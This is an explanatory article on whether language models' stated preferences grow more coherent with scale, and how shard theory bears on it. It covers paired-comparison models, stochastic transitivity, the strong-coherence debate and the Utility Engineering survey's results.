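# Do language models' preferences grow more coherent with scale, and does shard theory predict it?

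## What coherent preferences are and how they are measured in a language model

Researchers have asked language models of different sizes to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and the larger models' choices fit a single ranking of the outcomes better than the smaller models' choices do. Other researchers have found that a model's choices shift when they change the wording, the answer format or the role the model plays. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, holds that learned values are influences on decisions that become active only in certain contexts. Whether a model's values are stable or depend on context matters most for AI systems that act on their own. Anyone who knows an agent's utility function, a single scale that scores every outcome, can expect the agent to pursue it everywhere if the function is stable, but an agent's choices in a laboratory are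 a poor guide to its choices elsewhere if its values depend on context.

"Context" means everything in the input except the options themselves, including the wording, the assigned role, the task and the earlier conversation. "Prefers" is shorthand for a pattern in the model's answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the word in this as-if sense, without making a claim about the mechanism inside the model, and the measurements don't depend on one.

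### Rankings, gaps and cycles

In decision theory, a preference relation describes which of two outcomes an agent prefers, or whether the agent is indifferent between them. The relation is complete if it covers every pair of outcomes. It is transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse, the horse over ten dollars, and the ten dollars over the kayak. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking or set of scores can fit them, because the first two choices put the kayak above the ten dollars and the third puts it below. A cycle can also lose money. If the model owned the kayak, it would pay a cent to trade it for the ten dollars, another cent to trade those for the horse, and a third to get the kayak back, leaving it with the same kayak and three cents less. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences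 of Language Models*, point out that a counterparty could use such a money pump to drain money from the person the model trades for.

If preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call such preferences coherent in *Utility Engineering*. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 5 and 0. Real choices rarely meet these conditions perfectly, so in practice coherence is the degree to which a set of choices fits one stable ranking. There are several tests of coherence, and a model can do well on one and badly on another, so a claim of coherence means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

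Completeness is hard to measure because the usual survey question is a forced choice. It presents two outcomes labelled A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with a single letter. The model can't choose "neither", so its answers don't directly show when it has no ranking of the two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use a proxy, how decisively a model sticks to one outcome across variations of the same comparison. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean the share of probability that the model puts on the permitted labels. Most of their models score close to 1, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scores 0.758. Neither measure distinguishes indifference from the lack of a ranking. The standard way to distinguish them is to improve one option slightly. A chooser who is indifferent between the kayak and the horse should take the kayak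 once it comes with an extra dollar, but a chooser who has no ranking of the two may still have none.

### Why the answers are probabilities

Put the same question to a model twice and the answer may change. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $u_i$, the logit. A rule known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

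$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how randomly the model picks a token. Near zero, it almost always picks the top-scoring token, and at very high values every token becomes almost equally likely. Both research teams use a temperature of 1, so in a forced choice the model picks "A" or "B" at random, according to the probability it assigns to each. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can compute these probabilities directly. Some providers of closed models disclose the probabilities of the first token. Where they don't, the researcher has to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model each prompt ten times in most of their experiments.

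They also swap the order of the options, because many models favour one label regardless of which option it stands for. Buchanan and Foster gave models a choice between two identical portfolios, and in nine of twelve models one label took more than 95% of the probability on average. Both teams use the answers from the two orders to correct for this bias, but their methods can give noticeably different results. Suppose the kayak has an advantage of 1 over the horse on the logit scale, and label A has an advantage of 3 over label B. With the kayak as A, the gap in favour of A is 4 and the model chooses the kayak 98% of the time. With the kayak as B, the gap in favour of A is 2 and the model chooses the kayak only 12% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, which gives 55% for the kayak. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the two gaps, (4 − 2)/2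 = 1, which recovers the kayak's true advantage and corresponds to 73%. Both methods rank the kayak first, but pooling makes the model look almost indifferent.

### Two formulas for noisy choice

If answers are probabilities, a ranking has to predict percentages. The simplest formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives option A a score $a$ and option B a score $b$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a-b))}$$

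Two options with equal scores are each chosen 50% of the time. The higher-scoring option is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. The size of the gap therefore matters, unlike with the ordinal numbers above, where only the order does.

Softmax over two labels has exactly this form, with logits divided by temperature in place of the scores. This doesn't guarantee that a language model's preferences are coherent, because an option's score can change between prompts. The labels within a single prompt can always be ranked by score, but the kayak's score in a prompt against the horse need not match its score in a prompt against ten dollars. As Buchanan and Foster note, transitivity is an empirical claim about whether rankings from separate prompts agree.

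Thurstone's model, from 1927, is the other standard choice. It is a random utility model: each option's utility is partly random, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher draw. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit, the utility of option A follows a normal distribution with mean $m_A$ and variance $s_A^2$, the utility of option B follows one with mean $m_B$ and variance $s_B^2$, and the two draws are independent. The difference between two such draws is again normal, its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance is the sum of the variances. The probability that A comes out ahead is therefore

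$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ stands for the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies to the left of $z$.

A human example shows how the fitting works. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews a survey in which 303 Vienna students compared six universities two at a time as places to study abroad. The simpler Thurstone model, with equal noise for every option, gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so it predicts that students choose London over Paris with probability $\Phi(0.421)$, or 66%. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference; splitting the undecided evenly gives London 65.7%. The scores have no zero point, so they can't distinguish a person who would enjoy all six cities from one who would hate every one but gives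 the same answers.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Transitivity has to be redefined when preferences are measured as percentages. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two rates. If A beats C 60% of the time, the choices satisfy only the weak form. If A beats C 40% of the time, they satisfy neither. The majority choices then form a cycle, because weak stochastic transitivity is the same as transitivity of majority preference, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains.

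Bradley–Terry always satisfies the strong form. The score gaps add, so the odds multiply. Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by 4 to 1 gives 28 to 3, so A must beat C about 90% of the time. Thurstone's model also satisfies the strong form if every option has the same amount of noise.

The strong form can fail when options have unequal noise. Suppose option A has mean utility 2 and standard deviation 3, while B has mean 1 and C has mean 0, each with standard deviation 0.5. The formula then has A beating B 63% of the time and B beating C 92% of the time, but A beating C only 74% of the time, when the strong form requires at least 92%. The average utilities are fixed throughout, and the only unusual thing about the chooser is that A's utility varies a lot from draw to draw. Chawla and colleagues attribute the strong form to all random utility models, including Thurstone's. This is correct for the family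 as they define it, with identical noise on every option, but not for the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, which has a separate variance for each outcome. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) places normal-noise models in a class that guarantees an intermediate condition, under which A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent.

A failure of the strong form that is too large to be sampling error rules out Bradley–Terry and equal-noise Thurstone, but does not rule out Thurstone with unequal noise. If the weak form fails, all three are ruled out. Even the weak form depends on assumptions about the noise. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves it for noise with the same distribution on every option, and uses dice to show how it can fail otherwise. A die with faces 2, 4 and 9 (each twice)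 beats one with 1, 6 and 8 in five throws out of nine, the second beats one with 3, 5 and 7 equally often, and the third beats the first by the same margin. Each die is a random utility with a fixed distribution, yet the three form a cycle, which violates the weak form.

### How many cycles chance produces

A count of cycles should be compared with the number that random choices would produce. Three options make three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers. Six of them match the six ways of ranking three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A chooser who flips a fair coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time.

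Statisticians have used this coin-flip model since Kendall and Smith, who called such triples circular triads. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) recounts that they proposed counting these triads to measure how far a set of comparisons is from a global ranking. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as the number of options allows. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies it to language models. In a large survey, coin flipping scores close to 0, because it makes 25% of triples cyclic on average, and the maximum for 500 outcomes with a strict answer for every pair is about 25.2%.

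A chooser can have a low rate of cycles without having values. If it always took the option with the shorter description, it would never produce a cycle, ties aside. A moderate rate of cycles can come from noisy answers even when the majority preferences are transitive. For example, if a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each, single answers to the three questions still form a cycle 9% of the time.

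### What is being measured, and in which model

A language model gets its dispositions in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a forced-choice question with an answer or with another quiz question. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant through demonstrations of good replies, feedback from people or other models, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

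A language model can speak and choose as many different characters, or personas, and the assistant is one of them. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, put "You are Joe Biden" before their standard question and compared the resulting utilities with those of other simulated politicians. Coherence could come from either stage of training, or from the assistant persona in particular. We can't distinguish these possibilities using Mazeika and colleagues' survey alone, because all the models on their main list are chat models.

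Scale, the size of a model and of its training, also differs from capability, its score on benchmarks. *Utility Engineering* describes its trends as effects of scale but plots many of them against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, which measures capability. Scale and capability usually rise together, but the correlation is imperfect. The paper's list of models includes Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, all with 70 billion parameters, so any differences between their MMLU scores aren't due to parameter count.

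A stated preference is what a model says it prefers, while a revealed preference is what it picks when it must then carry out the choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as stated preference. Buchanan and Foster call the single letter their models return a revealed preference, as economists often do with choices in an experiment. By the stricter definition above, that letter is also a stated preference, because no money changes hands when a model answers "B".

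### Fitting choices and predicting them

A utility function can fit a small set of choices even when they are random. If coin flips decide every pairwise choice among three options, the results form a perfect ranking 75% of the time. The chance falls to 37.5% (24 of 64 patterns) with four options, and to about one in ten million with ten options, which make 45 pairs. If the comparisons never form a loop (A with B, B with C, C with D), some ranking will fit any set of answers. The Thurstone model is also flexible, because it has a mean and a variance for each outcome, or about a thousand adjustable numbers for 500 outcomes.

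Mazeika and colleagues test the fitted utilities on comparisons that were not used in the fitting. They count how often the utilities pick the same winner as the model; random answers would give 50%. Only the winner of each comparison counts, so a 51% preference is treated the same as a 99% preference. A high score therefore shows that the utilities put the options in the right order, but not that they predict the right percentages.

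Testing the utilities on held-out pairs with the same question template shows only whether the ranking extends to more comparisons of the same kind. A model could pass that test perfectly and still produce a different ranking under another role or wording, or when its answer has consequences.

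## What shard theory predicts about coherence

A ranking can fit a model's choices without explaining where they came from. Shard theory offers an explanation, although Turner and Pope first wrote it about people. Their main statement of the theory, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (September 2022), describes it as an account of what human values are and how they form in the brain.

### How reinforcement builds a shard

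Turner and Pope make three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex starts out with random connections, so it has no preference for juice or friendship at birth. Second, the brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict what it will sense next. This is self-supervised learning, because the brain's own input supplies the correct answers. Third, the brain also learns by reinforcement. The genome specifies some simple reward circuits, which respond to signals such as the taste of sugar and strengthen the computations that came just before.

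One example used to explain shard theory is a baby drinking juice. The sugar activates the baby's reward circuits, which strengthen the computations that led to the juice, such as those for recognising the pouch and reaching for it. These computations are then more likely to run the next time the baby sees a pouch. After many repetitions, the baby has a juice shard. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has formed. It is active only in contexts like those in which the reinforcement happened, so the juice shard may be inactive for most of the day.

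The reward circuits are too simple to identify which computation led to the reward. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests a crude rule they might follow, which is to strengthen whatever started running in the last thirty seconds. Under such a rule, one lollipop strengthens many computations at once: the response to a red disc in the middle of the visual field, the reach, the crying that brought the lollipop closer, and a few random twitches. All of these except the twitches reliably lead to more lollipops, so they keep getting stronger, while the twitches survive at most as tics. Udell concludes that a simple learner ends up with many shards, for all sorts of recognisable things that tend to come before a reward.

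Several shards can be active at once, but the baby can carry out only one plan. Turner and Pope describe the selection as bidding. An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that the baby's world model predicts will lead to juice, in ways that have worked before, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind. Bidding is a metaphor. A shard need not be an agent, and most shards don't plan or search. The theory doesn't specify how the brain adds up the bids or how much weight each shard gets, and coherence depends on both.

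### How shifting values could settle

Shard theory predicts that a simple learner's choices will depend on context. A baby with a juice shard and a shard for playing with adults may turn back and forth between the two. Udell describes a similar pattern in an adult who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Other shards keep this person away from alcohol while none is in sight, but once a drink appears, the drinking shard activates and takes over.

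This needn't last, because some shards can plan, and a shard that plans can win control. Suppose a person has a shard for work and a shard for video games, and the work shard leads the person to stay away from the console. Then only the work shard keeps being reinforced. Suppose also that the probability of following each shard is given by a softmax over their strengths, which both start at 0, and that each working day adds 1 to the work shard's strength. The chance of following the games shard falls from 50% to 27% after one day, 5% after three and 0.7% after five. Eventually a single shard's ranking governs every context. Udell likewise expects shards that plan to bypass simpler ones whenever the two conflict.

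Shards could also settle on a compromise. Turner imagines an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. If daydreams about dogs interrupt its work, the agent does worse overall and gets fewer diamonds and has less to spend on dogs. A consistent rule for trading one against the other would give it more of both, so each shard favours adopting the rule. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) quotes Turner's view that "utility is a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". Proponents of shard theory therefore accept that many minds built from shards would come to maximise expected utility, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves. On their account, the agent adopts a utility function late, as a tool, and would reject any function whose foreseeable results its existing shards oppose.

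Udell's account of moral reflection implies a more limited kind of coherence. When shards bargain well, they look for one policy that satisfies each shard in the contexts where that shard is active. The bargain doesn't determine what the policy does in other contexts, because no shard has a stake in them. Such an agent would choose consistently across familiar situations but unpredictably in new ones.

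These mechanisms depend on how well the shards plan and bargain and on how much reinforcement has already taken place, not directly on the size of the network. Larger language models are usually more capable, so a shard theorist can expect them to be more coherent, but only by also assuming that models with better benchmark scores have shards that bargain better. Coherence could even fall before it rises. Udell expects additional training to give a simple learner a wider range of shards, and more shards mean more ways for the context to change a choice.

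### The dispute over strong coherence

Daniel Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP by asking whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly optimise one coherent utility function or have a mishmash of desires that depend on context. The pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues for the second in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. DragonGod defines a strongly coherent system as one that always takes something close to the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function over states of the world. People and other animals don't behave like this. Fear, play and friendship helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people value these things for their own sake. DragonGod expects the same of any system produced by a search process such as evolution or neural network training, because the search strengthens whatever computations worked in each situation.

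DragonGod calls all of this low-confidence speculation and asks for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater scale. Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues' survey showed something similar, but for the much weaker property of having a ranking that fits the answers to one question template.

The case for eventual coherence rests on arguments like the money pump. An agent that loses money because its preferences are cyclic does worse by its own standards than it could, so it has a reason to change. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such arguments give advanced AI a push towards consistent goals, which Rohin Shah and others had disputed.

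DragonGod answers that an agent with many context-dependent values wouldn't want to become an expected utility maximiser. Few people would take a pill that turned them into one, because a single fixed utility function would wipe out much of what they care about. A commenter on DragonGod's companion post, *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* (2023), replies that it could happen anyway. Agents can make a terrible change to themselves, or build a successor with fixed goals, and lose everything they valued.

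The commenter is right that a bad outcome can still be likely, but the disagreement is more about whether the shards' weights depend on context. A bargain between shards produces a single utility function only if its terms hold in every context, which they won't if context keeps setting the weights. Neither side has shown whether the weights stay context-dependent in a trained network, and the answer determines the results of a preference survey.

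### Four ways to combine the bids

Since the theory leaves the combining rule open, the only way to get predictions about coherence is to try out particular rules. Suppose that two shards bid on three options. The first number is one shard's bid and the second is the other's: A gets (1, 0), B gets (0.6, 0.6) and C gets (0, 1). Each shard has a favourite, and B is the compromise. The agent multiplies each bid by the weight of its shard, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the totals are

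$$A = w, \qquad B = 0.6, \qquad C = 1-w$$

In a context where the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 0.8, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2, so the agent ranks A over B over C. In a context where the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, A and C swap scores and the ranking reverses. A researcher who runs an entire survey in either context will find a complete, transitive ranking that predicts every held-out comparison. If the researcher mixes the two contexts equally and pools the answers, each option beats each of the others half the time, and the agent looks indifferent among all three.

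Anyone who controls the context can still exploit the agent, even though its choices within each context are transitive. In the first context it will pay a cent to swap C for A, and in the second it will pay a cent to swap A back for C, so the cycle can be repeated indefinitely.

Under this rule, B can never come last, whatever the context, because both $w$ and $1-w$ would have to exceed 0.6 and they add up to 1. This excludes two of the six possible rankings of the three options. If a researcher knew the bids and saw B in last place, this version of the theory would be wrong.

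#### One shard at a time

The agent might follow a single shard on each occasion, depending on chance or some unnoticed feature of the input. Suppose the active shard ranks A over B over C 60% of the time, and B over C over A the other 40%. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C every time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as B does, and A falls short by 40 percentage points.

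A count of cycles would make this agent look almost random. If a researcher asks each of the three questions once, and the active shard is drawn afresh each time, the answers form a cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This has a probability of 0.6 × 1 × 0.4, or 24%, compared with 25% for an agent that answers by coin flip. The researcher has to repeat each question and compare the percentages to find the underlying order.

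With two shards, the majority choices can't form a cycle, because the shard that is active more often determines the majority choice wherever the two disagree. Three shards can produce a cycle. If one ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B, and each guides the agent a third of the time, then the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds.

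A failure of the strong form doesn't prove that a model has shards, however. A Thurstone model with unequal noise can produce nearly the same figures as the 60/40 mixture. In one such model, A has mean utility 2.53 and standard deviation 10, while B has mean 0 and C has mean −0.3, each with standard deviation 0.1. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 98% of the time and A beats C 61% of the time. This agent has one set of average utilities but is very unsure about A. Chawla and colleagues fit mixtures of rankings to the choices of language models, but a good fit doesn't show whether the variation comes from shards or noise. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find something in the context that predicts which ranking the agent will use.

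#### A different shard for each pair

The options can also determine which shard is active. "Context" has so far excluded the options, but a shard responds to anything the network represents, including the options. Seeing a kayak next to a horse might activate a shard concerned with upkeep, which favours the kayak. Seeing the horse next to ten dollars might activate a shard for companionship, which favours the horse. Seeing ten dollars next to the kayak might activate a shard for things that fit in a pocket, which favours the money. Each shard's ranking is sensible, but together they produce the cycle that opened the discussion of transitivity.

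Repeating the questions doesn't remove this cycle, because the agent's answers involve no noise and are the same every time. Such stable cycles rule out a single fixed ranking. With context-dependent weights, none of the results under one template ruled that out. The number of cycles in a survey depends on how much the shards overlap. Cycles are rare if a few broad shards handle most pairs. If every pair activates a shard unrelated to all the others, about a quarter of the triples form cycles, the same share as if coin flips decided the answers.

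#### A veto for every shard

Finally, the agent might change what it has only if every shard agrees. With the bids above, it would never trade A, B or C for one another, because each swap lowers one of the two bids. If there is a fourth option, D, with bids of (0.7, 0.7), the agent will trade B for D, which both shards prefer, but it won't trade A for D or D for A. So D is better than B, but A is neither better nor worse than either of them, which is the sign of incompleteness described earlier.

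John Wentworth analysed agents of this type in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines a committee of two that must agree on any change to a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. No utility function over toppings describes this behaviour, but nobody can drain the committee's money, because it never trades in a cycle. Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. He concluded that agents can have incomplete preferences without wasting anything, and that several utility functions in negotiation may describe people better than one.

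He withdrew part of this four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, after Nate Soares persuaded him that a committee with incomplete preferences does waste something. Wentworth and Lorell use their own tastes in pizza toppings as the example. Wentworth ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while Lorell ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if the only way to get from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, Wentworth vetoes the step from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell vetoes the step from anchovy to pepperoni.

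Wentworth and Lorell can do better with a contract in which each gives up a veto. Suppose they get 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and, on other evenings, 40 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they accept all of these, Wentworth gains 60 points and Lorell gains nothing, so he has no reason to sign. If a coin decides whether Lorell gives up his veto, they can expect to accept 20 swaps of each kind. On average, the number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each man gains 20 points. The contract also gives the pair a complete ranking whenever both vetoes are gone. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that it is stable only once it acts like a single utility maximiser.

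Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, and list several weaknesses. Both parties must expect the same offers, or they may not agree on the odds. The traders in the example also consider only the next pizza, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later ones. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that something outside the committee, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network, could do the looking ahead. This matters for language models because no contract can form while a model answers a single survey question, but training could remove the vetoes beforehand.

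A forced choice between A and C hides a veto because the model isn't told which option it already has. In a better test, the researcher tells the model that it has A and offers to swap it for C, then tells it that it has C and offers to swap it for A. If the model refuses both swaps, and still refuses after the researcher improves the offers, that is a sign of a veto.

### What would count for or against the theory

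Transitive answers under a single question template and high accuracy on held-out pairs don't distinguish an agent with one fixed utility function from an agent whose shards have different weights in every context. Either agent would produce these results. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the context and check what the changes in the answers depend on.

Shard theory gains support if a model's ranking of options differs between contexts and its reinforcement history predicts how. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model, rewarding one copy for choosing A over C in programming tasks and C over A in conversation, and the other for the opposite. The theory predicts that each copy's ranking will follow its own history and carry over to new prompts according to how closely they resemble programming or conversation. If both copies instead came to treat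 A and C alike in every context, the rewards would have averaged out into one general preference, which would count against the theory. One stable ranking across roles, tasks and formats from early in training would also count against it, because the theory predicts that context-dependence comes first.

Context-dependence alone is weaker evidence for shard theory. A model might favour label A over label B, or change its choice when a word changes, without having a shard related to the options themselves. Calling each effect a shard explains nothing unless someone can identify the reinforcement that produced it.

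Critics object that shard theory predicts little because it is compatible with both coherent and incoherent large models. It can explain a coherent model by saying that its shards have bargained, and an incoherent one by saying that they haven't bargained yet. The theory also lacks a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a network. Its proponents reply that it still limits which actions a shard can explain, because a shard is active only in contexts like those in which it was reinforced. They argue that a model's reinforcement history should therefore reveal which goals a given situation will activate.

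The reply is good when researchers know the training history, as they do for a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. It is much weaker for a commercial language model, whose developers seldom publish the examples they rewarded. It also covers only the claim that values depend on context. The theory doesn't say how much capability or training the shards need before they settle on one policy, so a coherent model is only weak evidence for it.

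Shard theory predicts little about coherence, but evidence about coherence can still count for or against it. Suppose, for illustration, that shard theory gives a 50% chance that a certain model has one preference ranking across contexts, while the hypothesis of a single fixed utility function gives 90%. Finding one ranking would then shift the odds towards the single utility function by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, while finding several would shift them towards shard theory by a factor of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Finding several would also support other theories that predict context-dependence.

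In his overview, Udell lists human behaviour that shard theory fails to explain. For example, people get better over their lives at working out which past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event, although the simple circuits that assign credit shouldn't have improved. He writes that such puzzles might well falsify the theory, and that it will probably not work out.

### Whether the theory applies to text prediction

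A more basic problem is that shard theory is about reinforcement, while language models are trained mostly to predict the next token. Udell connects the two by treating supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, as a special case of reinforcement learning where the network's outputs don't affect what it sees next. He expects the theory to have implications for such networks too, but describes its predictions about language models as less confident than those about reinforcement learners.

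The mathematics supports the connection up to a point. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $c$ for the text so far. In pretraining, each step adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)$$

where $x$ is the token that actually comes next in the training text. The adjustment makes that token more probable after similar text. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a token $y$ itself, receives a reward $R$, and the direction is

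$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid c)$$

The two expressions match if $R$ is always 1 and the token comes from the training text. In both cases, training strengthens the computations that made a token more likely in its context, so a base model should also have influences on its output that are active only in some contexts.

But these influences need not be the model's own values. Pretraining strengthens the computations that predict what a juice lover would write next, and also those that predict what someone who hates juice would write. The model learns to continue text from speakers with many different preferences, and the text so far determines which preferences its output expresses. A base model's choices should therefore vary with the role it is given, simply because it is a good text predictor, whether or not shard theory is true.

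Pretraining also lacks the mechanism by which a shard gains control. The work shard grew because it kept the person away from the console, which deprived the games shard of reinforcement. A network that only predicts text can't do this, because its predictions don't affect which document comes next. It also doesn't suffer the losses that would push a mind to make its preferences about dogs and diamonds consistent. The theory's prediction of context-dependence carries over to base models fairly well, but its prediction of growing coherence mostly doesn't.

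DragonGod's posts describe a broader version of shard theory, in which any search process produces systems that run whatever computations were associated with good performance in the past. This version easily covers text prediction, but it predicts less about what a system will value, because almost every trained network fits the description.

Reinforcement learning in post-training restores some of what is missing, because the model now produces the outputs that earn reward, and in a task with many steps its early actions affect what it sees later. But the process still differs from a baby's, which builds its model of the world and its first shards at the same time, with crude concepts such as a red disc. A language model has already learned concepts like honesty and money from text before anyone rewards it for a choice, so its shards could attach to broad concepts from the start and be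 active in far more contexts than a baby's. If so, post-training could produce broadly consistent choices without any bargaining between shards. If base models are already as coherent as the assistants made from them, such bargaining isn't the cause, and shard theory provides no particular explanation for the coherence.

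## Forced-choice surveys across models of different size

The best-known evidence that larger models choose more coherently is a survey in *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues put online in February 2025 and published in revised form at NeurIPS later that year. They concluded that language models have value systems. The survey shows that capable models' answers have a definite order, but it is less clear that the order itself improves with scale or that it should be called a value system.

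### How the survey works

The survey covers 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. Some involve the respondent directly ("You receive a horse", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's"). Others are about the world, such as a fall in poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and a few are about AI systems, such as Japan granting some of them citizenship. The team tells the model that two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The team collected 20 answers for each pair it tested, ten with the options in each order.

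The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and testing them all would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The team tested 8,965 pairs, about 7%. They first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted the Thurstone model to the answers. Then they added pairs in batches of up to 500, refitting the Thurstone model after each batch. They favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities, because a predictable answer adds little information, and pairs whose outcomes had few comparisons so far.

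The team picked the held-out test pairs at random. These are easier on average than the pairs in the later batches, because many of them compare a disaster with a gift. The accuracy score therefore depends on how varied the outcomes are, as well as how well the model ranks them.

### Trends against benchmark scores

The main survey covers 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, though an appendix to the NeurIPS version lists 28 open chat models. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the survey doesn't cover the much more capable models released since. Mazeika and colleagues plot each measure against the models' MMLU scores and report these correlations, where 1 or −1 would put every model on a straight line and 0 would mean no linear trend:

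| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | 0.873 |
| Rate of cycles (logarithm) | −0.787 |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.756 |
| Error on lotteries with stated probabilities | −0.874 |
| Error on lotteries with unstated probabilities | −0.676 |
| Error on steps towards an outcome | −0.556 |
| Open-ended answers that match the top-ranked option | 0.873 |

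Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over all the pairs. Answering by coin flip would score about 59% rather than 50%, because one option usually gets more than ten of the 20 by luck. The NeurIPS version adds a simulated coin-flipper, whose confidence is 58.7% and whose fitted utilities predict 50.3% of held-out choices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 90.3% on confidence and 92.0% on prediction, which is too far above the coin-flipper to be explained by luck.

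The figures for cycles are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues write that the rate drops below 1% in the largest models, but they report a logarithm of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is about 2.5% in the base 10 their graph uses. The coin-flipper's figure, −0.484, converts to 33%, although coin flips should make only 25% of triples cyclic. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its cycle rates are more useful for comparing models than as exact percentages.

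A model could score about the same as GPT-4o without ranking the 500 outcomes precisely. Suppose a model sorts them into five grades of equal size, from terrible to wonderful, and chooses at random between outcomes with the same grade, such as a kayak and a horse. Two random outcomes have different grades 80% of the time, and the fitted utilities always predict those choices. They predict the other 20% correctly half the time, so their total accuracy is 90%. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all share a grade, which happens 4% of the time. Random choices produce a cycle in a quarter of those cases, so 1% of triples are cyclic. The model's average confidence would be about 92%. All three figures are close to GPT-4o's.

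### Lotteries, stepping stones and open questions

The remaining trends concern properties that a ranking needn't have. An agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model's fitted utilities are 0.6 for receiving $100 and −1 for receiving nothing. A lottery with a 50% chance of each should then have a utility of −0.2. If the model's choices between the lottery and other outcomes imply a utility of 0.1 instead, the error is 0.3. The average error falls as MMLU scores rise, but it is still about 0.3 in the best models, on a scale where most fitted utilities lie between −3 and 3.

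Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. They found a similar trend and suggest that the models take account of how likely the events are. But a model that gives similar utilities to all the Democratic candidates could do well without any sense of the probabilities, because any weighted average of those utilities will be close to the right answer. Comparing the results with an unweighted average would show how much the probabilities contribute.

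The lottery test also relies on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which a Thurstone model infers from how noisy the choices are. An agent could maximise expected utility and still fail the test if the noise in its answers didn't reflect how strongly it preferred one outcome to another. Some of the improvement with scale may also just reflect less noise. A weak model's fitted utilities are unreliable, so it will seem to value lotteries badly however well it handles the probabilities.

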